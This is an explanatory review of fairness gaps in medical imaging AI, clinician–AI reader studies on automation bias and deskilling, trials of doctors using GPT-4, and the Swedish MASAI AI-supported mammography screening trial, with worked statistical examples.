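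In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) report average scores of 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin, which they call a "strong fairness signal". On collections that had supplied no training images, the averages were 0.843, 0.770 and 0.532. But the dark-skin group in the first set had only five images, against 1,587 in the light-skin group, and its scores varied so much that the standard error of its average is about 0.14. The team had also used another network to estimate skin tone. When one team member sorted the images by eye instead, 23 showed dark skin. These averaged 0.84, against 0.90 for the rest, which is not a significant difference. On unseen collections the averages were 0.75 and 0.84, a significant difference. A gap probably exists, but the evidence that it is as large as 0.16 is weak.

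### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. They trained a network to label X-rays with diseases from a list or with "no finding". Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the network labels "no finding". A system that sorts patients by urgency would put these patients at the back of the queue.

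On MIMIC-CXR the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Gaps often widened where two of these groups overlapped. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The pattern for sex and age was similar in CheXpert but not in ChestX-ray14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The ChestX-ray14 test data included only 37 X-rays labelled "no finding" from patients over 80, and the data came from an NIH hospital that admits patients selected for research.

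Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was wrongly clearing patients in certain groups, because a network that was merely less accurate for those groups would make more errors of both kinds.

Foundation models still differ in accuracy between groups of patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, an audit published in 2025, found that the underdiagnosis rate on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

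### Networks that infer race

The network in the chest X-ray audit received only images, so its results could depend on race only through the pixels. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) tested whether scans contain information about race, which radiologists generally believe they do not. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and stayed accurate at outside hospitals.

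The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses with 0.61, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an image, and they still succeeded when the team filtered the images until radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays.

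In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tested a network trained only to detect disease. They froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its features, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. A network can therefore learn features that reveal race without being trained to predict it. This result does not show whether the network uses race in its diagnoses, and Gichoya and colleagues did not measure any new differences in diagnostic accuracy.

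In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks on MIMIC-CXR. Networks whose features contained more information about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger differences between those groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. Shortcut learning would produce this pattern, but a correlation across networks does not prove that they used the demographic information to make their predictions.

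### Possible causes

The usual explanation for such gaps is too few training cases from the smaller group. The best evidence is that Daneshjou and colleagues closed the gap in two models by fine-tuning them on their photographs. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. All the photographs came from Stanford, so the result may not hold elsewhere. On chest X-rays, group size explains much less of the gap. Women make up 48% of the MIMIC-CXR data. Yang and colleagues' oldest and youngest groups were nearly equal in size, yet the gap between age groups reached 30 points.

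Image quality could also differ between skin tones. Dermatologists rated the Stanford photographs of light and dark skin about equal in quality, but a general rating can miss image features that affect a network's accuracy. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, found that skin tone was only weakly related to errors in outlining lesions, while low contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin was associated with larger errors. Most of their patients had type I or II skin, so the study provides little direct evidence about dark skin.

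Biased labels are harder to detect, because an audit normally uses the same kind of label as the training data. In the Stanford study, three dermatologists judged the photographs without seeing the patients. Their majority vote caught 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin, so a model trained on such labels would learn to miss more cancers on dark skin. An audit against those labels would count many of the misses as correct. For the chest X-rays, programs extracted the labels from written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether these programs work equally well for all groups.

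In dermatology, the mix of diseases may matter more than any of these. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap in AUC between light and dark skin disappeared, though the gaps remained for the other two models. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds only a small effect of skin tone in the same photographs and asks whether a different mix of diseases explains more of the fall in accuracy. Similarly, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, reports that the best entry in a 2019 skin lesion competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% in balanced accuracy on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics, and that it had particular difficulty with diagnoses missing from its training data.

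### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and doctors act when the risk is 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated in groups A and B, which have 1,000 people each, but the disease is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 400 | 200 |
| Given a risk of 60% | 600, of whom 360 are ill | 200, of whom 120 are ill |
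| Given a risk of 10% | 400, of whom 40 are ill | 800, of whom 80 are ill |
| Sensitivity | 360/400 = 90% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Specificity | 360/600 = 60% | 720/800 = 90% |

A given score implies the same risk in both groups, yet the model misses 10% of ill people in group A and 40% in group B. Now suppose instead that sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in each group. Then 320 of the 440 people flagged in group A are ill (73%), but only 160 of the 320 flagged in group B (50%). The reason is Bayes' rule:

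odds of disease after a flag = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × prior odds

If a model has the same error rates in two groups, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both. The odds after a flag can then match only if the odds before it did, unless the model makes no errors. A calibrated model with many possible scores might have equal error rates at one threshold, but if the disease is more common in one group, flagged patients in that group would have a higher average risk.

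Group B has more missed disease and fewer false alarms, as the underserved groups did in the chest X-ray audit. This pattern can therefore arise from unbiased scores when disease is rarer in one group. In the audit, disease was much rarer among the youngest patients, and the network was right more often when it cleared a younger patient than when it cleared an older one. Prevalence probably explains part of the age gap, but it is less clear that it explains the gaps by race and insurance. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that missed disease should be equally common in every group even when prevalence differs, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears is harmed either way.

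### The dispute over remedies

In the example, a hospital could equalise sensitivity at 60% by ignoring a random third of the flags in group A. Doctors would miss 120 more ill people in group A, and nobody in group B would benefit. Yang and colleagues call this effect "leveling down" and warn that methods for enforcing equal error rates often cause it.

The alternative is a lower threshold for group B. To reach 90% sensitivity in that group, the hospital would have to flag three quarters of the people with a 10% risk, which would find 60 more ill people and raise 540 more false alarms. Real models have finer scores, so the trade-off is usually less extreme, and it may be worthwhile for a dangerous but treatable disease. However, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see practical obstacles. Separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group, and self-reported race has no sharp boundaries.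 The two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three insurance types in their data would need 180 thresholds, many of them estimated from very few patients.

Changing how a network is trained avoids the need for a separate threshold for each group. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods, including one that gives rarer groups more weight and one that penalises features from which a second network can predict the patient's group. The standard network missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some of the methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. As expected from the arithmetic, networks with smaller error gaps between groups for "no finding" had larger calibration gaps.

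The gains in fairness often disappeared at other hospitals. The team tested the networks on five outside collections, looking at 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic. In eight of them, networks that were fairer on the Boston data were also clearly fairer on the outside data. The relation was weak in three and reversed in five. One network trained on Stanford's X-rays missed disease in men and women about equally often at Stanford, but in Boston its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

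On data from new sources, networks whose features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller accuracy gaps between groups than networks chosen for having the smallest gap on data from the original source. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that information about race could be removed from a network's features, because the signal is spread over the whole image. Reducing this information can still help even if some remains. But it would be a mistake to remove information about a characteristic that affects risk, such as sex in breast cancer.

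The least disputed remedy is to collect data from new patients in underrepresented groups. When Bencevic and colleagues instead trained their networks more often on the few dark-skin images they had, the gap remained. Leo Celi, one of Gichoya's co-authors, said in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that adding more representative data is "not a panacea".

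### Groups missing from the data

Most studies cannot compare accuracy between groups because their data don't record which groups patients belong to. Only two of Yang and colleagues' six X-ray collections include race. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 of its X-rays lack this information and audits by race cover only these sicker patients. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded Hispanic ethnicity inconsistently. MASAI, the large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, has no data on ethnicity.

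Fahad and colleagues reviewed 24 imaging studies, three of which examined fairness. They included only studies with some element of responsible AI, such as explanations or privacy protection, so the share in the whole literature is probably lower. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that performance fell by 10% to 25% on unseen populations, and that studies drew mostly on public datasets from a few regions, with little data from low- and middle-income countries.

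Even if studies recorded each patient's group, an audit would still need about 140 patients with the disease in every group, the same number a hospital needs to set its own threshold. If seven in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, finding 140 cases requires screening 20,000 women from each group. A study would have to enrol 400,000 women to include that many from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

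## Experiments on clinicians working with AI

In most hospitals a clinician sees the software's output and then decides, so patients depend on the accuracy of the two together. Measuring the accuracy of each separately cannot establish this, because clinicians may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or look less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

Experiments on clinicians working with AI use one of two designs. In the first, the same clinicians read stored cases with and without AI output, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Comparing each clinician with themselves cancels out differences in skill. In the second, researchers randomly assign clinicians to read with or without AI, which avoids repeat readings but needs many more participants. Both kinds of experiment normally take place outside live care and have the same drawbacks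 as other reader studies.

### How a good reader and a good model can make a worse pair

Suppose a radiologist classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and a model classifies 920 correctly.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 850 | 50 |
| Radiologist wrong | 70 | 30 |

If the radiologist always knew whom to trust, the pair would get 970 right. What happens in practice depends on the 120 scans where the two disagree. Let a be the share of the model's correct advice that the radiologist accepts on those scans, and w the share of its wrong advice. Then

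correct answers = 850 + 70a + 50(1 − w)

A radiologist who accepts 20% of the AI's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice corrects 14 misread scans but misreads 35 that they would have read correctly alone. Together, the radiologist and the AI read 879 scans correctly, fewer than either would alone.

If the radiologist accepts right and wrong advice equally often, the total is 900 + 20a, which lies between the two individual scores. The pair can score below both only if the radiologist accepts wrong advice more readily than right advice. This could happen if the model's errors fall on ambiguous scans, where the radiologist is unsure and easier to persuade, while its useful corrections contradict mistakes the radiologist feels sure about.

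### Wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which run from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

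| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The size of the effect is harder to judge because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, and some of the 12 misleading cases might have been difficult anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures describe how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product.

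In a later British experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with commercial software. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of them. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six. Eye tracking showed that readers also rested their gaze on these images slightly less often.

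A set with so many errors exaggerates the harm to a screening programme, but the loss can be scaled to a lower error rate. The German network described earlier missed about 15% of the cancers that screening had found. If readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on that 15%, it would fall by about five points overall, and readers would have to gain nearly six points on the other 85% to offset that loss.

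Marks on healthy breasts did not cause the same harm. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software had marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One reason may be that the software printed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman whose marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her when reading alone, and two with the AI. But all readers read the cases without the AI first, so some of the change could come from seeing them again.

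Less experienced readers seem more vulnerable to false marks from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

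AI can also improve readings in experiments of this kind. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent longer looking at the lesions, although sensitivity and specificity did not change detectably. The test set did not contain an unusually high number of AI errors. Experiments with an ordinary error rate come closer to measuring AI's net effect than those with many planted errors, which measure how much harm an error does.

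### Why a better model did not improve radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the net effect of AI assistance with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray with an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

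The model had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's unaided answer with the model's reached 0.88, so the two answers contained different information. With AI assistance, the radiologists' probabilities moved 18% closer to the model's, but on average the radiologists were no more accurate. Clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

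Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when it gave a middling one. They also got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its score is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. An ideal radiologist would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own view (d = 1), counting only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own view, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent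 of their own, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray.

An example shows how the two errors combine. A radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% (odds of 0.25), then sees an AI score that is four times as common in patients who have the finding as in those who don't. If the AI has detected something entirely new, the odds should rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a chance of 50%. If it has only reacted to the shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the chance should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at odds of 0.25^0.88 × 4^0.26 = 0.42, a chance of about 30%, in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

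In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's score supported one conclusion on its own and the opposite conclusion once the researchers accounted for what the radiologist had seen. In these cases, showing radiologists the AI's output made them less accurate, as the theory predicts.

The experiment is limited by its model, which dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without marking anything on the image. Another limit is that the reference standard was the opinion of five specialists, so "accuracy" means agreement with them. The results followed the same pattern under several other reference standards, including one built from the participants' own readings.

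### Which clinicians benefit

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists from the same experiment, using 15 chest X-ray findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained from AI, so hospitals could not rely on these traits to give AI only to the staff it helps. This does not contradict Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects against wrong advice, because a radiologist who resists advice in general will also reject some that is right.

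Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI assistance either. They appeared to when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same readings, because a radiologist who was unlucky in the first round tends to do better in the second, with or without AI. The link disappeared when the researchers measured them on different patients. Studies that did not separate the two measurements may have reported a benefit for weaker readers that was due to chance.

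The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, on a scale of 0 to 100, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare, but the radiologists evidently could not filter them out. Health workers in Nigeria had the same difficulty with advice from an LLM.

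In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed all 227 radiologists and found that gains from AI were associated with calibration, or how well a radiologist's confidence matches how often they are right, as well as with accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, less accurate ones gained more from AI. Among equally accurate ones, better-calibrated radiologists gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. That is as large as the average gain, which took accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. But the association with calibration was not significant when Martin measured calibration in two other ways, or in an approximate reconstruction of Yu and colleagues' sample. The association is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to use in deciding who should have the software.

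Reliance on AI also changes over time, which experiments lasting a few sessions cannot capture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Agreement rates alone don't show whether they had learned when the software was right or had simply stopped questioning it.

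### Doctors with a chatbot

Giving clinicians an LLM can change their performance as little as giving them an AI image reader. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 alongside their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six unpublished written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

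Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. The researchers had refined its prompt, while the physicians had no training in using the chatbot, and 14 of the 50 had used it at most once before. The cases were also tidy summaries, so nobody had to question a patient or decide what mattered in a long record. Even so, the physicians had a tool that could have raised their scores by 16 points. By the earlier formula, they either seldom asked it the right question or accepted little of its correct advice.

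Later trials changed the task or the interface. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about what to do for a patient, where several answers may be reasonable. Those with GPT-4 scored 43%, against 36% for those without it, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the gain.

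*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The clinician and the model each wrote an assessment, and the model then described where the two agreed and disagreed. In the trial of 70 clinicians, those with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who worked with the model scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The model alone scored 90%.

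The gap therefore narrowed from 16 points to between 5 and 8. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the gap did not clearly close, and no group of clinicians beat the model. The redesigned interface is a likely reason for the improvement, because it made clinicians consider each disagreement instead of relying on them to think of questions. But the cases, participants and scoring also differed between the trials. Isolating the effect of the design would require a trial that randomised clinicians to either the plain chatbot or the collaborative one.

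*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that training in how to use AI is another change that may bring larger benefits. The trial was closer to real practice, with software that listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. The researchers saw signs of overreliance, a particular risk at that stage because an early suggestion can influence which questions the doctor asks next.

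### Loss of skill

Clinicians who come to rely on AI may do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software draws a box around possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using such software at the end of 2021. They measured how often the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the software. The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the endoscopists missed about one in five patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

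The fall is unlikely to be chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, and hurried endoscopists find fewer polyps. Three months also seems a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures.

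A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
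| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were about the same afterwards as at the start, so the group had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the software. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the group's result is imprecise. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

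The two studies also examined different situations. The Polish endoscopists were using AI for some patients but not others during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and fade once the software is gone. If so, the endoscopists had become less watchful but still knew how to find polyps. This explanation is consistent with an earlier eye-tracking study, which found that endoscopists' eyes travel less when the software is on. The Polish situation is the relevant one for a hospital that has AI in only some rooms or whose system sometimes fails.

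Other evidence is mixed in quality and mostly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced, though endoscopists may have been improving for other reasons, which could hide a decline. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with the software later did better on quality measures than those taught without it. Their study was retrospective and compared only six endoscopists.

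### When the clinician sees the output

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways hospitals can divide the work between AI and clinicians: the AI replaces one of the two readers in double reading, sorts examinations by risk, or shows its marks while the radiologist reads. The last arrangement, which Taib and colleagues used, gives the software the most influence over where the radiologist looks.

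When the AI replaces one reader, the radiologist reads the scan without seeing its output, so the output cannot bias that reading. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the model would agree correctly on 850 scans and disagree on 120. If a third reader settled 75% of the disagreements correctly, 850 + 90 = 940 scans would be read correctly, more than the radiologist or the model would get right alone. The third reader would need to settle at least 58% of the disagreements correctly to match the model. The third reader normally sees the AI's marks, so automation bias can affect that decision. Nobody looks again at the 30 scans that the radiologist and the model both got wrong.

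Sorting, or filtering, uses the software's score to decide how much human attention a case gets, as in the MASAI trial, where one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the riskiest. The software can also decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide their chest X-rays between radiologists and AI. If missing a finding is considered very harmful, the best division involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction. The AI decides the rest alone, because radiologists who saw its confident predictions did worse than those predictions and took no less time. Like the Norwegian triage simulations, this calculation assumes that radiologists would read the harder remaining cases as they read the full set.

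The easiest change is to show the AI's output only after the clinician has recorded an opinion. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), recommends this to trainees as protection against anchoring on the software's answer. There is little direct evidence for it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which clinicians diagnosed first, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. That order lets researchers count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one, but the analysis includes no group that saw the advice first. *From Tool to Teammate* randomised the order, and the scores of 85% and 82% did not differ significantly. However, the model was right on most of those cases, and recording an opinion first should help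 mainly when the AI is wrong. To measure that benefit, a trial would need many cases on which the software fails, like the 14 missed cancers in the British experiment.

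## Randomised trials in breast cancer screening

A randomised trial in a working screening programme avoids the artificial conditions of reader studies and lets researchers follow the women afterwards to count the cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. The first such trial of AI was Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in southwest Sweden.

### How MASAI worked

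Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 of them opted out of the trial. Once a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the images. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

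In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. The table shows the results at each score for the first 39,996 women in this group, from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023).

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Marks on suspicious areas | Cancers found |
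|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

The program failed to score the other 306 women, who had ordinary double reading.

Radiologists saw the score from the start, read the images without the marks, and then switched the marks on. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, as in the control group.

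Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely and to miss fewer tumours when they knew it was likely. MASAI therefore tested sorting, scores and marks together, and its results cannot show how much each contributed.

### Cancers found at screening

The 2023 paper was a safety check on the first 80,033 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading found 244 cancers (6.1 per 1,000), and double reading found 203 (5.1 per 1,000). The ratio of the detection rates was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), just short of statistical significance.

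Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 examinations an hour, but they did not measure reading time. The real saving may be smaller, because the software mostly removed second readings of normal-looking mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read.

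Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported on all the women. AI-supported reading found 338 cancers and double reading found 262, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765 respectively. The gain was larger than in the safety analysis. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to the software, but chance could also explain the change.

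The gain was also much larger than in two earlier prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Those studies used different software and added it to the reading process in other ways.

### The final result on interval cancers

The researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome before the trial began. A method that takes far less work can be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate, so they designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a preset margin. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers.

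Gommers and colleagues published the result in January 2026. The table combines their figures, those of Hernström and colleagues, and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
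| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below the margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. There were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women with double reading, and the confidence interval for AI-supported reading runs from about 62 fewer to about 32 more.

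The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. If interval cancers were equally likely with either method, a gap of at least 11 cancers in either direction would occur by chance about four times in ten. If AI truly reduced interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 1,900 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At the Swedish rate, that would require more than a million women.

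Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% reduction as an effect of the software. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" without a confidence interval, and Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. Hall (2026) called the decreases "significant" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. An expert panel correctly called the 12% reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

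The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. It had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 interval cancers larger than 20 mm, compared with 48. The largest difference was in invasive cancers other than luminal A, which has a better outlook, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even for the largest difference, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08.

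The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The calculation counts interval cancers as missed:

AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Its value to patients therefore depends on how the extra cancers would have progressed if left undetected.

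### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Overdiagnosed women receive treatment they do not need. Published estimates of its frequency range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Because MASAI was randomised, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If the software had only caught would-be interval cancers earlier, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would have meant about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. A difference of 65 or more in the totals would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Many of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been found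 at the next screen, later still, or never.

Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as detected cancers. In the extreme case where all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would give AI-supported reading a sensitivity of 273 out of 355, or 77%.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. In the safety analysis, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the control group had 38. Lång and colleagues saw this difference as a possible sign of overdiagnosis. Older software that marked mammograms had also raised detection of in situ cancers without finding more invasive ones, with a 34% rise in one study. In the full trial, however, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. Each group had three cases of the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer in the milk ducts, and about half of the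 extra in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade.

Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel took as a sign of real benefit. But invasive cancers that would never have caused harm would also tend to be small and confined to the breast, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. In support of the panel's view, the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group.

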